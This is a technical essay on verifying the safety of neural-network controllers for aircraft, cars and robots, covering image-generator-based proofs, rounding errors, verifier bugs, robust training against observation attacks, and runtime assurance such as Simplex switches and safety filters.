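### Specifying what a camera may see

Nobody can specify in pixels every picture that shows a runway. The taxiway questions in the verification competition avoid this problem with a second network that generates the camera images. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, used this method for a small aircraft that taxis down a runway using a camera on its wing. The controller's network reads a picture of 8 by 16 grey pixels and estimates the aircraft's sideways position and heading error.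 A simple formula turns the two estimates into a steering angle. The researchers then added an image generator:

1. They collected 10,000 pictures from a flight simulator and recorded the aircraft's position and heading for each.
2. They trained a second network, the generator, to produce a realistic picture from a position, a heading and two extra numbers. The extra numbers account for other differences, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible.
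3. They connected the generator's output to the controller's input.
4. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, used a verifier to bound the steering angle in each, and calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next.

The proof shows that the aircraft stays on the runway from any sideways position if its heading error is reasonably small. For heading errors under 10 degrees, the computed reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to a small region near the centreline.

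All of this holds only for pictures that the generator can produce. One generator the researchers tried made only views from between the centreline dashes, so even a sound proof based on it would have covered no view of a dash. They rejected that generator, but the one they chose often made flawed pictures when the extra numbers were near their limits of −1 and 1. They therefore restricted each number to between −0.8 and 0.8, which removed 36% of the combinations. The proof doesn't have to cover flawed pictures, so the cut was reasonable, but which pictures the proof covers now depends partly on the researchers' judgement.

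The researchers measured the generator's coverage by calculating how close it could come to each training picture. This can't reveal conditions missing from the training pictures, which all came from one 200-metre stretch of a simulated runway. They left other weather and times of day to later work. The pictures are also very simple. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, note that the originals were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, so reducing them to 8 by 16 grey pixels left 128 of 216,000 values.

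*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) replaces the generator's extra numbers with physical quantities, such as the lighting, and gives each a range, so an engineer can see which conditions a proof covers. The paper's smallest model of the runway pictures has 50,000 parameters and reproduced unseen pictures more accurately than an earlier generator with 2.76 million.

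They also studied a car that must brake for a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. In the table, a cell counts as failed if at least one simulated run from it was unsafe. Similarity measures how well the generated pictures match the simulator's, and 1 is a perfect match.

| Image model and proof method | Similarity | Proved | Failed | Unresolved |
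|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older generator, grey; Cai, Fan and Bak | 0.449 | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Older generator, grey; Akinwande and colleagues | 0.449 | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |
| New model, colour; Akinwande and colleagues | 0.823 | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 |

The only complete result is for the generator with the less realistic pictures. The colour result is also for a simplified controller. The original benchmark estimates distance with a design called attention, which verifiers handle badly, so the researchers used a simpler network. In about ten hours on a graphics processor, they proved 120 cells with the simpler network and only 10 with the original design. But the simpler network's average error was 0.38 metres, compared with 0.17 for the original, so an engineer who insists on a proof may have to install the less accurate network.

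Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their models only on simulated pictures, and acknowledge that nothing formally connects the models to a real camera. Tests on real camera data would help, and a monitor that detects unfamiliar pictures while the system is running could also help.

### Errors in estimating the state

Another approach avoids modelling pictures by treating the camera and network together as a sensor that reports the true state plus an error. The aim is to find how large the error can be before the system becomes unsafe. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this approach to the same taxiing problem.

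Hamilton-Jacobi analysis gives each state x a value V, the smallest safety margin that the system will have from then on if every error is as harmful as possible. For the aircraft, the margin m(x) is the distance to the edge of the runway. At the final time, V is simply m(x). The program then works backwards. In short time steps of length Δ, the rule is

V(x, t) = the smaller of m(x) and the lowest V(x′, t + Δ),

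where x′ is any state that the aircraft could reach in one step, given the allowed errors. If V is above zero at the start, no sequence of allowed errors can push the aircraft off the runway in the time analysed.

The researchers took their error limits from tests on simulator pictures. With limits that covered 99.68% of the observed errors, they proved that an aircraft starting on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds. When they widened the limits to cover 99.7%, the same controller was unsafe.

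The limits that passed still exclude 0.32% of the observed errors. If errors outside the limits are as common in use as in the tests, one would occur about every five minutes at one picture a second. A single one might do no harm, because the proof allows for the worst permitted error at every moment. But the proof doesn't cover errors outside the limits, and real pictures may produce larger errors than simulated ones.

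The analysis also helps engineers choose a better controller. Lin and colleagues repeated it for many settings of the steering formula and found some that stay safe at 99.7%. If the formula reacts too strongly to the estimated sideways position, it overcorrects when the estimate is wrong and can steer the aircraft off the runway.

Random testing is a poor substitute for this analysis. In a second study, of a rover avoiding obstacles in the dark, the researchers simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each state on a grid, and these runs missed many unsafe states that the analysis found. The rover's position error grows by up to 0.1 metres each second its headlights are off, so the researchers calculated how long it could safely drive before switching them on. Switching them on in time keeps the error within the limit assumed in the proof.

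### The timing of commands

A small modelling choice can change whether a system meets its safety specification. In one task from the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report, a pendulum starts 1 to 1.175 radians from upright and must be within 1 radian of upright from half a second onwards. The network gives a new command every 0.05 seconds, and the motor holds it until the next one. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all proved that the pendulum meets this specification. The fourth program, immrax, models the command as changing continuously, and in that model the pendulum fails because, from the largest starting angle and speed, it is still outside the limit after half a second.

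The two results are compatible because they concern different systems. Most digital controllers hold each command until the next one, so the proof is more relevant here than the failure. But a result that depends on such a detail suggests a thin safety margin, and a computer that sometimes delivers a command late would match neither model.

A proof can also miss a failure if it assumes that the controller updates its command continuously. Suppose x changes at the rate u, and the controller sets u = −3x. With continuous updates, x shrinks toward zero. If the controller holds each command for one second, x goes from 1 to −2, then to 4 and then to −8. If it holds each command for 0.1 seconds, x goes from 1 to 0.7 to 0.49 and continues toward zero. Engineers should therefore model the timing of the hardware they will install, including any delays.

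### Rounding

Many proofs treat the network's values as exact real numbers, but computers round them. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. The order of operations therefore matters:

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

Because of rounding, two computers that add up a neuron's inputs in different orders can get different outputs from the same network. In 2020, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed that rounding errors could make a network misclassify an input that a verifier had "proved" it would classify correctly. Manino, Farias and colleagues write in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the proofs verifiers produce.

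Their simplest example is SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the sigmoid because it takes less computation:

SoftSign(x) = x/(|x| + 1).

In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 when x is about 0.000003 higher. This drop is harmless in itself, but when two commands have nearly equal scores, an error of that size can change which one the controller chooses. Errors can also add up over many layers.

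One possible remedy is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the verifiers were right on 11%, wrong on 3%, and gave no verdict on the rest, so more than a fifth of their verdicts were wrong. The verifiers couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time.

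A more practical remedy is to prove that the system stays safe despite a limited error, and then write code that keeps its rounding within that limit. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) extends the VerSAILLE method, which proves a network safe by showing that it gives only commands permitted by an envelope. It shows that an envelope can be safe in exact arithmetic but fail with the slightest error.

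Their example is a robot that can only move towards a wall. If it is p metres away and keeps each speed v for T seconds, the envelope permits any speed with Tv ≤ p. At the wall, the only permitted speed is zero, and any error above zero causes a collision. Stopping earlier doesn't help, because repeated small errors can still carry the robot to the wall. If the robot can also reverse, it can allow for an error of up to δ by choosing a speed with

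T(v + δ) ≤ p.

At the wall, it then reverses at speed δ, and even the worst error only brings it to a standstill.

The cruise-control envelope from the original VerSAILLE work had the same weakness, because it allowed states in which only perfectly executed full braking avoids a crash. Suppose a car is 10 metres behind another, closing at 10 metres a second, and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. At full braking, it needs all 10 metres. If the brakes deliver only 4.99 metres per second squared, it needs 10.02 metres and hits the car ahead.

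Teuber, Lohar and Beckert revised the envelope, proved it safe again, and proved that an existing network stays within it even if the acceleration is wrong by up to 1 unit. The network check took 9.3 minutes, compared with 2 minutes without allowing for errors. A program then generated code that runs the network with rounding error guaranteed to stay within that limit. They did the same for the two VerticalCAS networks that VerSAILLE had proved safe.

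The limit has to cover error in the acceleration from every source. If rounding error alone is allowed to reach the limit, there is no margin for error from worn brakes.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is a large program and can have bugs. In the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report, eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one main-track answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Agate had 955 such answers, NeuralSAT 94, nnenum 58, SuperSimple 14 and ACT 10. SobolBox had two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN had one each.

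These totals combine false reports of faults, which waste an engineer's time, with false proofs, which are more serious because they can put an unsafe controller on the road. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples, so many of its 955 errors were probably false reports of faults.

A low count of detected false proofs is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox declares a network safe after searching a sample of inputs, and its developer says these verdicts are unsound, but it still got credit for 204 of them. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they can catch a false proof only if another program finds a valid counterexample.

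In 2026 the competition organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples. Earlier rules accepted inputs and outputs that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a network safe while another produced an accepted counterexample, and both could count as correct. Now the input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the safety requirement exactly, the counterexample overrules any claimed proof. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the verifier that submitted the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't overrule a proof. The organisers' run also involves rounding, so the closest cases remain uncertain.

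Questions with known answers are a better test. The competition's set of logic puzzles contains 50 that have a solution and 50 that don't, and its designer knew which were which before turning the puzzles into networks. A verifier that reports a proof for a puzzle with a solution has a bug, even if every other verifier gives the same result.

The strongest remedy is for a verifier to produce a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. The answer "no counterexample exists" may depend on thousands of cases. A checkable proof would list each case and its bound. The checker would confirm, without searching, that the cases cover every allowed input and that each bound follows from the weights. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs in the competition as a longer-term goal.

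A verifier without bugs can still check the wrong property. Networks usually receive rescaled inputs, so someone has to translate a requirement in metres into the network's numbers. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, in *Vehicle*, call the difficulty of joining the two kinds of proof the embedding gap. In their example of a car in a crosswind, the requirement covers sensor readings from −3.25 to 3.25 metres, but the verifier receives a range from 0.09375 to 0.90625. An engineer would have trouble spotting a mistake in the second range. The Vehicle language also handles this rescaling, which removes this source of error as long as Vehicle is correct.

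### Is a conditional proof still worth having?

Defenders of formal proof can accept all these gaps and still argue that a conditional proof narrows down the causes of a failure. In the crosswind example, if the car leaves the road despite the proof, then the limits on the wind or the sensor error, the equations of motion, or the proof itself must be wrong. Investigators have a short list of causes to check, and engineers know in advance what to measure.

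The proof can't show how likely those conditions are to hold. The crosswind proof also has no safety margin. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.3 metres instead of 0.25, the bound on the car's distance from the middle of the road rises from 3 metres to 3.15. That is past the edge of the road, so the proof fails.

For any accident that a correct proof rules out under its assumptions,

chance of the accident ≤ chance that assumption 1 fails + chance that assumption 2 fails + …

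This bound is useful when the chances on its right-hand side are easier to establish than the chance of an accident. Engineers can remove some of them before the system goes into use, by proving a limit on the rounding error or checking the verifier's proof independently. They can also measure the wind and test the sensor against a more accurate one.

The chance that the error in a camera-based estimate exceeds its limit is harder to reduce. Engineers have to estimate this chance from samples, and showing that it is below one in a billion would take about as many failure-free trials as showing the same for the whole system. The taxiing proof is far from that level. In the test pictures, 0.32% of the errors fell outside its limits, so its bound for a single picture can't be much below 3 in 1,000, although the true chance of leaving the runway may be far lower.

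## Can training make a controller less sensitive?

Training can make a controller much easier to prove safe. Sasaki and colleagues report a 2026 competition that included a task designed to measure this. A simulated robot starts near the point (3, 3) and has six seconds to reach a square around (0, 0) without entering a square obstacle. The organisers supplied two controllers of the same size, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other was trained on sets of possible states instead of single states. The table gives the time, in seconds, that each program took to prove each controller safe.

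| Program | Ordinary training | Training on sets |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 | 2.3 |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 | 22 |
| JuliaReach | Not proved | 7.6 |
| immrax | No result | 33 |

Most of the extra time went on splitting the starting set. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the ordinary controller and 25 for the one with set-based training. Set-based training made CROWN-Reach's proof six times faster and CORA's about 180 times faster. The sixfold speedup is probably the better guide, because the same group in Munich develops both CORA and the training method. The comparison covers only one pair of controllers on one task. Two programs proved both controllers safe, so the comparison shows that training made the proof easier, but not that it prevented a collision.

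Ordinary training does not directly limit a controller's sensitivity, because the reward depends only on how well the controller performs on the inputs it receives. Researchers have changed the training objective in several ways to correct this.

### Training against an attacker

Write J(π) for the average total reward of a controller π. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the controller with the highest J(π). Adversarial training looks for the controller that achieves

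max over π of [ min over ν of J(π, ν) ],

where ν is any rule for changing the controller's inputs by up to ε at each step. The inner problem is to find the most harmful changes for the current controller, and the outer problem is to adjust the controller so that it does well despite them. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training programs rely on a search or train a second network to act as the attacker.

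*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a simple early training method, from 2017, that periodically added altered states to the training data. According to *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025), such methods made controllers only slightly more robust.

Choosing the attacker's strength is harder for a controller than for a classifier, because each change the attacker makes also affects later steps. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot on a narrow bridge. If the attacker can completely hide the robot's position there, the robot cannot learn to cross, and it learns nothing useful from falling. A weaker attacker would leave it unprepared in other states. The paper proposes adjusting the strength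 to how critical each state is, and reports better results than with a fixed strength.

The left-turn experiments by Fan and colleagues illustrate what adversarial training can achieve. Their attacker is a network that plans over many steps and is rewarded only when the car crashes. They report that their method improved the success rate by at least 27.9% over the best earlier methods. The table gives the percentage of simulated turns completed without a collision.

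| Perturbation bound | New method | DARRL | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 100 | 98.5 | 100 |
| 0.01 | 96.0 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| 0.03 | 74.5 | 57.3 | 35.4 |
| 0.05 | 87.2 | 68.2 | 6.5 |

The 27.9% is a relative gain over DARRL, an earlier adversarial training method, at a bound of 0.05, and equals 19 percentage points in absolute terms. At a bound of 0.01, the new method did slightly worse than both DARRL and unprotected SAC. The tests also favoured the new method, because it had trained against the kind of attacker they used, while DARRL had trained against one that looked only one step ahead. The fall in collisions from 32% to 13% is still substantial, though it leaves about one crash in eight attempts.

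### Penalising changes in the command

In 2020, Huan Zhang and others proposed penalising a controller during training if a small observation error could change its command. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* credits them with the standard mathematical model of this problem, and with pointing out that a single controller that is best from every state may not exist. In simplified form, the objective is

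J(π) − κ × the average over states s of [ max over s′ of D(π(s), π(s′)) ],

where s′ is any state within ε of s, D measures the difference between the two commands, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. If D is the squared difference, and the worst s′ changes an acceleration command from 0.5 to 0.8, the penalty for that state is 0.09κ.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this penalty with adversarial training. It uses controllers trained with safe reinforcement learning, which maximises reward while limiting how often the controller breaks a safety rule. In the circle tasks the rule is to stay inside a boundary, and in the run task it is to stay in a corridor and under a speed limit. The table gives the average number of steps, out of at most 300, in which each controller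 broke its rule under attacks with a perturbation bound of 0.1.

| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Against an attacker that raises reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Against an attacker that causes violations | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| With random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Penalty, version "kl" | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty, version "klmc" | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
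| Penalty, version "klmr" | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

Adversarial training helped somewhat on CarCircle but made results worse on DroneRun. Testing with random noise would have been misleading, because it would have shown violations on CarCircle falling from 48 steps to between 0.1 and 15 for the controllers trained on altered inputs. The penalty reduced violations on every task, but the penalised DroneRun controller earned a reward of 553 without any attack, compared with 1,137 for the unprotected one. The researchers excluded one controller because it earned almost nothing even without an attack. They tested only one controller for each combination of task and training method, so some of the differences may come from chance in training.

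They also found that a controller can be safer simply because it keeps a larger margin. On a fourth task, CarRun, another training method produced cars that drove more slowly and earned 7–15% less reward. These cars broke no rules at bounds up to 0.1. At a bound of 0.2, they broke rules in 29–68 steps, compared with 257 for the standard car.

### Training on sets

Adversarial training and the penalty usually rely on a search for harmful inputs, which can miss the worst one. Certified training instead calculates a bound that covers every input within ε and improves that bound. The Lyapunov training by Shi and colleagues, described earlier, works this way. *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) developed a version for networks that learn from labelled examples, and Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*,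 extended it to controllers. Their method repeats four steps:

1. Replace the current state with a zonotope that contains every observation within ε of it.
2. Pass the zonotope through the controller to enclose every command it could give.
3. Apply the command at the centre of that enclosure and record the reward.
4. Adjust the weights to raise the predicted reward and shrink the enclosure.

For a controller with one output, step 4 amounts to increasing

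Q(s, c) − (η/ε) ln d,

where c is the central command, Q is a second network's prediction of the total reward, d is the width of the enclosure, and η sets the weight given to robustness. Because of the logarithm, halving the width is worth the same amount whether the enclosure is wide or narrow. Shrinking it makes the command less sensitive and also reduces the excess that builds up in a reachability proof, which helps to explain the navigation times.

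Wendl and colleagues judged the controllers by a proved lower bound on their total reward. In each task, the penalty grows with the distance from the target, so their program finds the greatest distance in the reachable set at each step and adds up the penalties. They could verify set-trained controllers for perturbations up to nine times larger than the other methods allowed. For a drone that moves only up and down, they could still prove that a controller trained with ε = 0.1 was stable at ε = 0.15.

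The extra computation was moderate. On the navigation task, ten rounds of this training took 4.4 seconds, compared with 2.4 seconds for ordinary training and 12.4 seconds for a version that also passes sets through the reward-predicting network. Training alone guarantees nothing, so engineers still have to verify the finished controller. The motion of a simulated hopping robot was too complex for current verifiers, so the researchers could show only that its controller resisted the attacks they tried.

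### Limiting the Lipschitz constant

Engineers can also build the limit into the network. If they rescale each layer's weights during training so that its gain never exceeds 1, the network's Lipschitz constant can't exceed 1 either, so the output error can't be larger than the input error. This bound holds for every input, and engineers don't need a verifier to establish it.

The limit restricts what the network can compute. The layer-by-layer bound for the |x| network is at least 2, so under a limit of 1 the network could compute only half of |x|. More seriously, the limit can prevent a controller from bringing the plant to its target. If the plant x′ = 2x + u from earlier is started from two different states, the 2x term doubles the distance between them at each step. The commands from a controller with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can differ by at most the distance before doubling, so the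 states never get closer together. No such controller can bring both of them to the target, however well it is trained.

Even when a less sensitive controller can do the job, the loop as a whole may handle errors worse. Suppose the command is u = −K(x + e), where e is a sensor error of at most ε. Then

x′ = (2 − K)x − Ke,

and for K between 1 and 3, the largest error in x that can persist is Kε/(1 − |2 − K|).

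| K | Largest change in the command | Largest persistent error in x |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.1ε | 11ε |
| 1.5 | 1.5ε | 3ε |
| 2 | 2ε | 2ε |
| 2.5 | 2.5ε | 5ε |

The least sensitive controller has by far the largest error because it barely corrects the plant's tendency to drift, while the most sensitive one overcorrects. Reducing sensitivity therefore helps only up to a point that depends on the plant.

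Fan, Wei and colleagues found a similar case in the left-turn experiments. When they made small changes to single observations, a policy called TD3 had the steadiest commands of the methods they compared with their own. But its success rate fell from 74% without an attack to 5% under an attack with a bound of 0.05. They conclude that local smoothness does not guarantee robustness.

### What robustness costs

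The cost is clearest in image classifiers, because researchers can count the correct answers. Ladner and colleagues give results for networks that had certified training on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered pictures that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy counts only those for which a verifier also proves that no change within ε can alter the answer. These are the results for two networks of the same design:

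| Perturbation bound | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |

Training for a bound four times as large lowered ordinary accuracy by 26 percentage points. Even if every picture whose check timed out at 8/255 were safe, the certified accuracy would be only 36.83%. Therefore, for at least a fifth of the pictures, the network classified the original correctly but a permitted change could make it misclassify the picture.

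These figures do not predict what a controller with a few named inputs would lose. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 input values, and small changes to them can add up, while the navigation robot has four inputs. A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, but a controller's small errors can cancel out or add up over many steps.

The loss in performance varied widely between controllers. In the left-turn experiments, the new method averaged 12.57 metres a second without an attack, about 4% slower than the fastest method. The penalised DroneRun controller lost half its reward. Wendl and colleagues' most robust drone controller climbed more slowly and reached its target later, and they note that such controllers can do worse than ordinary ones when perturbations are small or absent.

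Some methods let engineers choose the balance directly. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, train a controller to maximise

ω × ordinary performance + (1 − ω) × worst-case performance,

with ω between 0 and 1. The two goals sometimes call for opposite changes to the weights. In one version of the method, the program then removes from each change the part that directly opposes the other. This makes training more efficient, but someone still has to choose ω. A delivery robot in an empty warehouse and a car at a busy junction would probably need different values.

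### Tested attacks and proved bounds

For any controller and perturbation bound,

proved lower bound ≤ true worst-case reward ≤ lowest average reward under any tested attack.

A good result against today's attacks may not last, because a stronger attack can lower the figure on the right. In Fan, Jiang and colleagues' study, the best penalised CarCircle controller broke its rule in 0.8 steps under an attack prepared without access to its network. When the attack used the network's gradients, the controller broke the rule in 7.5 steps.

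Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, offer even weaker evidence. They left a simulated driving network unchanged and filtered its inputs, which reduced the collision rate under attack from 0.50 to 0.09 on a highway and from 0.69 to 0.02 in a merging task. But they used only one attack, designed against the network without the filters, so the results don't show how the system would perform against an attacker who took the filters into account.

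The left-turn results also suggest that a test can miss the worst case. The new method had more collisions at a bound of 0.03 than at 0.05, although every change allowed at 0.03 is also allowed at 0.05. If the researchers tested the same controller at both bounds, the attack at 0.05 must have missed changes that would have caused more collisions. If they trained a separate controller for each bound, the two figures aren't directly comparable.

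A better attack can't lower a proved bound, but the bound can be far too pessimistic. Wendl and colleagues found that controllers trained against particular attacks resisted those attacks better than ordinary controllers did, but their proved bounds were no better. Adversarial training may still have improved the true worst case, because the enclosures may have been too loose to reveal an improvement. Set-based training has an advantage in this comparison because it shrinks the enclosures. The navigation results weaken that objection, because the set-trained controller was also easier to verify with programs that use other kinds of enclosure.

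Both kinds of evidence apply only to the perturbations someone chose to consider. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), for example, assumes that the training program is given ε or an upper limit on it, and that the attacker changes only what the controller observes. A controller trained this way may have no protection against a worn brake that delivers less force than commanded. Nie and colleagues' method covers altered commands instead, but only up to a fixed ε.

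## What can catch a dangerous command while the system is running?

Runtime assurance adds a simpler component that checks the network's commands during operation and overrides them when needed. It is useful because proofs and robust training cover only the conditions that somebody considered in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it because neither design nor testing nor verification can by itself guarantee that a learned system will meet only situations its engineers anticipated. The monitor that could shut off the InnoCube satellite's network is a basic form of runtime assurance.

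### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, set out in a 2001 article. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts:

- a high-performance controller that nobody has to trust, such as a neural network
- a simple, safe controller that serves as the backup
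- a monitor that selects which of the two controls the plant.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the idea with a sorting problem. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but can't verify a fast one. They can still use the fast one if a small verified program prevents it from adding, changing or deleting items and then checks that the finished list is in order. If the list is wrong or late, the slow program sorts it instead. The result is always correct, and it usually arrives quickly.

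Commands to a car or aircraft are harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a given command is correct. Sha's method checks whether the backup could still keep the system safe afterwards. Let R be the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely. The monitor accepts a command only if the system will stay safe until the next check and will then be in R. Otherwise, the backup takes over at once. If the sensors and the equations of motion are accurate, a system that starts in R will therefore be in R at every check, however bad the network's commands are.

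Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example, although neither of its controllers is a neural network. Its normal controller is complex software that Boeing developed for that aircraft. The secondary controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. While the normal controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can handle.

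*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) describes how Phan and others later adapted the design to neural network controllers. Another version handles groups of vehicles, but it is much harder to get right because the safety of one vehicle's command depends on what the others do.

### When the switch has to act

Suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 metres a second. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds. The worst command the network could give is to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared until the next check. In that time the car would travel

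20 × 0.1 + ½ × 3 × 0.1² ≈ 2.0 metres

and reach 20.3 metres a second. It would then need 20.3²/(2 × 5) ≈ 41.2 metres to stop. The switch must therefore act by the time the obstacle is about 43.2 metres away.

An engineer who considered only the car's present speed would calculate a stopping distance of 40 metres. If the switch used that figure and checked when the car was 40.1 metres from the obstacle, the network could still accelerate the car. The car would then start braking at 38.1 metres and hit the obstacle at about 5.6 metres a second, or 20 km/h.

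The distance also depends on how well the brakes work. If they take 0.2 seconds to respond, the car covers another 4.1 metres and the switch must act by 47.3 metres. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the switch must act by 53.5 metres even without that delay. A cautious engineer would allow for both, and the car would then often brake when it didn't need to.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out that engineers also need rules for returning control to the network. If the network regained control as soon as its command became acceptable, the car might alternate between braking and accelerating. Requiring a larger margin to return control than to take it away would reduce this.

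### Shields for a short list of commands

Switching to the backup is often a bigger change than safety requires. When a controller chooses from a short list of commands, a shield can instead remove the dangerous ones and let the network choose from the rest.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it can raise or lower its speed by one cell per step, or keep it the same, and then it moves at the new speed. At a speed of 3, the robot needs 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 free cells to stop. The table shows what happens if it has 5 free cells.

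| Command | New speed | Cells left | Cells needed to stop | Shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | 4 | 1 | 6 | Blocks |
| Same speed | 3 | 2 | 3 | Blocks |
| Slower | 2 | 3 | 1 | Permits |

With 6 free cells, the shield would also permit the same speed, because the robot would have 3 cells left and need 3.

For a system with many states, a program can calculate the shield in advance by working backwards. It marks every unsafe state, then keeps marking states in which all commands could lead to a marked state until it finds no more. In each remaining state, the shield permits only commands that can't lead to a marked one. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) notes that shields can also enforce temporal-logic rules about the order and timing of events, such as never entering a junction before the light turns green. The calculation needs a finite model of the plant, which is practical only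 for fairly small systems.

### Filters that choose the closest permitted command

Acceleration and steering angle can take any value in a range, so a filter can make a much smaller correction. In the braking example, the highest acceleration that still leaves the car room to stop falls gradually as it gets closer:

| Distance to the obstacle at the check | Highest permitted acceleration, m/s² |
|---|---|
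| 43.3 m | 3 |
| 42.5 m | 1.2 |
| 42 m | 0 |
| 41 m | −2.5 |
| 40 m | −5 (full braking) |

At 42.5 metres, a Simplex switch would brake fully, while a filter would only reduce the acceleration from 3 to 1.2.

Barrier-function filters apply this idea to several commands at once. As in the earlier proofs, h(x) is a function that is zero or above in the safe region. Let u_N be the network's command and x′ the state that the plant's equations predict for a command u. Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Safety Filter*, give the problem that the filter solves at every step:

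choose u to minimise ‖u − u_N‖², subject to h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x),

where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The first part keeps the command as close as possible to the network's. The condition prevents the safety margin h from shrinking by more than a fraction γ in one step, so it can't fall below zero.

Suppose a drone must stay within 3 metres of a starting point, measured along a line. Its position is x, its command u is a velocity that it reaches immediately, and each step lasts 0.05 seconds. With h = 3 − x and γ = 0.1, the condition is

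3 − x − 0.05u ≥ 0.9(3 − x), or u ≤ 2(3 − x).

At x = 2, the drone may fly outwards at up to 2 metres a second, so the filter would leave a command of 1.5 unchanged. At x = 2.9, it would reduce the same command to 0.2.

For the car, the distance to the obstacle would be a bad choice of h, because it can still be large when the car is already too close to stop. The distance minus the braking distance works, because full braking always keeps it from falling. Engineers sometimes train a network to provide h, but an unverified network gives no guarantee of correctness (*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, 2025). The problem can also have no solution, for example when limits on the command conflict with the safety condition. Tan and colleagues' proof assumes that a solution always exists, and their drone switches to a stop command when it can't find one.

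### Flight tests on a fighter jet

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports a September 2024 test of a related filter on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16. A human pilot gave the commands instead of a neural network and tried to break the limits. The test is still relevant because the filter uses only the command and the aircraft's state, so it would treat a network's commands the same way.

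The filter repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn. Here h measures how close the aircraft would come to breaking a limit before it completed the turn. The filter then mixes the two commands:

u = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−βh) when h is above zero and λ = 1 otherwise.

The backup's weight, λ, rises from close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot has control, to 1 at the edge of the safe region, where the backup has full control. The constant β determines how early the backup takes effect. Mixing the commands this way takes less computation than the usual barrier-function method, but the result may not be the safe command closest to the pilot's.

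The aircraft completed all 14 test points in five flights. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft crossed neither. In others, it exceeded a g-force limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than they do in the filter's model.

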